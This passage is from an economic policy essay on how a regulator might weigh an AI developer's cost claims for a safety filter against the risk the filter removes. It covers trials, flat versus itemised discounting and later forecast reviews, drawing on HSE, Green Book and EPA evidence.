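The threshold still falls within the total of £45m to £65m, but the dispute is now much smaller. Computing and false blocks come to £35m, so the developer may omit the safeguard only if engineering costs more than £25m a year. If the safeguard lasts three years, the build would have to cost more than £65m, 30 per cent above the developer's own forecast.

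### What a trial would settle

A six-month trial could narrow the range further. The regulator should publish the £60m threshold, the three-year life and the counting method before the trial starts, so that neither side can choose them after seeing the results.

The trial would measure the false-block rate accurately and with little work. The developer already logs how many requests the filter blocks, so reviewers only need to find the share that were harmless. If they read 1,000 blocked requests chosen at random, they will know that share to within about three percentage points. Customers can help check the logs by counting blocks themselves. In a June 2026 statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that business customers who use its programming interface would receive a reason for the refusal when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request.

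The developer would have to compare groups of users under different settings to measure how much value users recover, and six months should be long enough for that. The trial would also show whether the build was on budget, but not how long the safeguard will last, which is one reason to agree on a figure beforehand.

Meanwhile the developer should keep the safeguard in place. HSE presumes that a duty holder will adopt a measure unless the cost is shown to be grossly disproportionate, and the developer has not yet shown that. Wrongly removing the safeguard would also be a bigger mistake than wrongly keeping it. If the safeguard turns out to cost £65m a year, keeping it for six months will cost the developer £2.5m more than the test allows. If it turns out to cost £45m a year, going without it for six months will expose the public to £10m of risk that the developer had a duty to remove.

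An economist could fairly object that even at £45m a year, the trial costs £22.5m to remove £10m of risk. That objection is to the gross disproportion test itself. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have rejected this safeguard at the start, since every cost estimate in the range is more than twice the benefit.

The developer's better objection is that the trial could decide the result. The Green Book tells officials to ignore money already spent when they decide what to do next. Once the developer has spent £50m on the build, the safeguard costs only £40m a year to keep, which is below the threshold however far the build went over budget. The regulator could avoid this by requiring a cruder filter that the developer already has and letting it postpone most of the spending on the new one until the trial ends. This would block more harmless requests for a few months, a trade-off Anthropic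 accepted with Fable 5's first biology filter. Tests of the cruder filter would overstate how many harmless requests the finished one would block, so the regulator would need to test the new design separately, for example in a shadow deployment.

### Mistakes to avoid

The simplest mistake is to apply one discount to the whole claim. If the claim is £100m, dividing it by 1.5 gives £67m and the developer may omit the safeguard, but dividing it by 2 gives £50m and the safeguard is compulsory. The result depends on a number that nobody can defend, since Fraas and colleagues could not say whether even EPA's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. A flat discount also assumes that every part of a claim is wrong in the same direction, but cost forecasts for preventing pollution and for cleaning it up erred in opposite directions.

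A flat discount would also reduce measured costs. If a developer has metered £20m of computing, past overestimates of vinyl chloride compliance costs don't justify recording it as £10m. The regulator may still correct a measured cost for a wrong baseline or a documented fall in prices, but it needs separate evidence for each correction.

A regulator who doubts a developer's cost figure can easily correct for the same doubt twice. HSE ties the disproportion factor to the size of the risk and the severity of a possible accident, but the factor also provides a margin for error, because a measure goes ahead even when its cost is well above its benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs £70m and removes £20m of risk, and the factor is 2. The threshold is £40m, so the developer may omit the safeguard. If the regulator raises the factor to 3 because of the doubt, the threshold rises to £60m and the developer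 may still omit it. If the regulator also cuts the cost figure by a quarter for the same reason, the cost falls to £52.5m and the safeguard becomes compulsory. The regulator should correct the cost for errors it can identify, such as a block rate twice the measured one, and leave the remaining uncertainty to the factor.

The same thing happens if the regulator splits the claim and then divides the corrected total by 1.5 because developers usually exaggerate. The record of past claims was a substitute for evidence about this one. Once the regulator has that evidence, it should apply the record only to the parts that are still forecasts, which here means engineering.

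Finally, a regulator that examines only the cost will miss errors in the benefit. In the Office of Management and Budget's sample, agencies overestimated benefits even more often than costs. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), a review of that work, found problems with the comparison, so the result is a reason to check a benefit figure but not a formula for reducing it. The Green Book requires officials to lower a project's expected benefits as well as raise its costs. In the example, a benefit of £15m instead of £20m would lower the threshold to £45m, and almost any cost between £45m and £65m would then excuse the developer. An error of a quarter in the benefit therefore matters as much as the whole engineering dispute, and estimates of how much AI risk a safeguard removes are likely to be wrong by far more than that.

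### Whether discounting punishes honest developers

The main objection to discounting is that it hurts honest developers and encourages the others to exaggerate more. This objection is right about a flat discount. Suppose the regulator divides every claim by 1.5. An honest developer whose safeguard costs £80m reports £80m, the regulator records £53m, and the developer must adopt a safeguard that the test would have excused at its true cost. A rival whose safeguard costs £50m reports £100m, the regulator records £67m, and the rival is excused. Next time the honest developer will report £120m so that the regulator records £80m. If the regulator responds to the higher claims with a larger discount, developers will raise their claims again.

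Correcting each part of the claim separately removes most of this incentive, because a developer can get full credit for any part it supports with evidence. The regulator doesn't reduce the computing figure, because the developer metered it. If the developer had also sampled its traffic before making the claim, it would have reported the right block rate, and the regulator wouldn't have needed to reduce that either. Exaggerating a figure that the regulator can measure gains the developer nothing and makes its other figures less believable. The regulator must also be willing to raise a figure when the evidence supports it, as with the engineering range, which goes up to £30m. If corrections only ever reduce claims, developers will treat them as a flat discount.

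A small developer may not be able to afford a large test on users, so the regulator could accept a published result for a similar filter or pay for the test. Developers also choose what to measure, so one could measure its computing use carefully but never measure how much value users recover. If a developer could easily have collected a figure and didn't, the regulator can reasonably use the estimate least favourable to the developer.

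Forecasts are the hardest case, because an honest developer can't measure the cost of work it hasn't done. The Green Book bases the size of a correction on the proposing organisation's past errors where those are known, and uses general figures only where they aren't. An AI regulator could do the same, accepting a developer's next forecast with little or no correction if its last few were accurate. A developer that exaggerated would then face larger corrections later, even if the exaggeration worked at the time. As with fines for inaccurate forecasts, a developer might waste money to protect its record, so the regulator would also need to compare its costs with those of similar developers.

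### Planning the later review

None of this works unless someone eventually compares forecasts with outcomes. Fraas and colleagues found that researchers have mostly done this where data already existed. Studies of power stations dominate the field because government agencies were already collecting data for each boiler. Fraas and colleagues recommend that EPA include in the final rule a plan for the later study. The plan could name the outcomes to measure, the period, the methods, the control group and the baseline, and help the agency decide which data to collect. They also want the data made public so that outsiders can do their own reviews.

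For the safeguard in the example, the regulator could publish a plan like this with its decision:

| Forecast | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Computing, £20m a year | Metered use each month, for each version of the filter |
| False blocks, 0.5% of requests | Number of blocks, with a random sample for reviewers to read |
| Half the lost value recovered | Results for users under stricter and looser settings |
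| Engineering, £50m to build, then £5m a year for three years in all | Spending on the safeguard, and the date it goes out of use |
| Risk removed, £20m a year | Tests of how often the model gives dangerous help, and any incidents |

A control group is much easier to arrange before a rule starts than after. Fraas and colleagues suggest using rules that take effect at different times for different firms, or that apply only above a certain size. A developer could introduce a stricter setting for a random half of its accounts a month before the rest and compare the two groups. It would be safer to keep the same protection for everybody on the most dangerous requests and vary the setting only on borderline topics.

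The regulator should also keep the original forecast unchanged and record every later change to the rule. Of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues examined, EPA altered four after issuing them, which made the comparisons harder to interpret. For nine of the rules, studies found unexplained differences between forecast and outcome. Asking developers to report how they complied, as well as what they spent, would make such differences easier to explain. Where a rule takes effect gradually, Fraas and colleagues favour a review partway through, because the agency can still change the rule. EPA carried out such a review for its greenhouse gas limits on cars. AI safeguards change so quickly that a first review after a year would make sense.

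Agencies have little incentive to check their own forecasts, so a legal duty may be necessary. The law requires Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and the office uses the results to look for persistent bias (OBR, *Forecast evaluation report*, 2026).

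An AI regulator would not need many reviews to improve on the guess of 1.5 to 2. If the spread is 0.7, a dozen independent comparisons would be just enough to distinguish a typical overstatement of 1.5 from none. In practice the regulator would need more, because only a few companies build frontier models and forecasts from the same company are likely to share the same errors.
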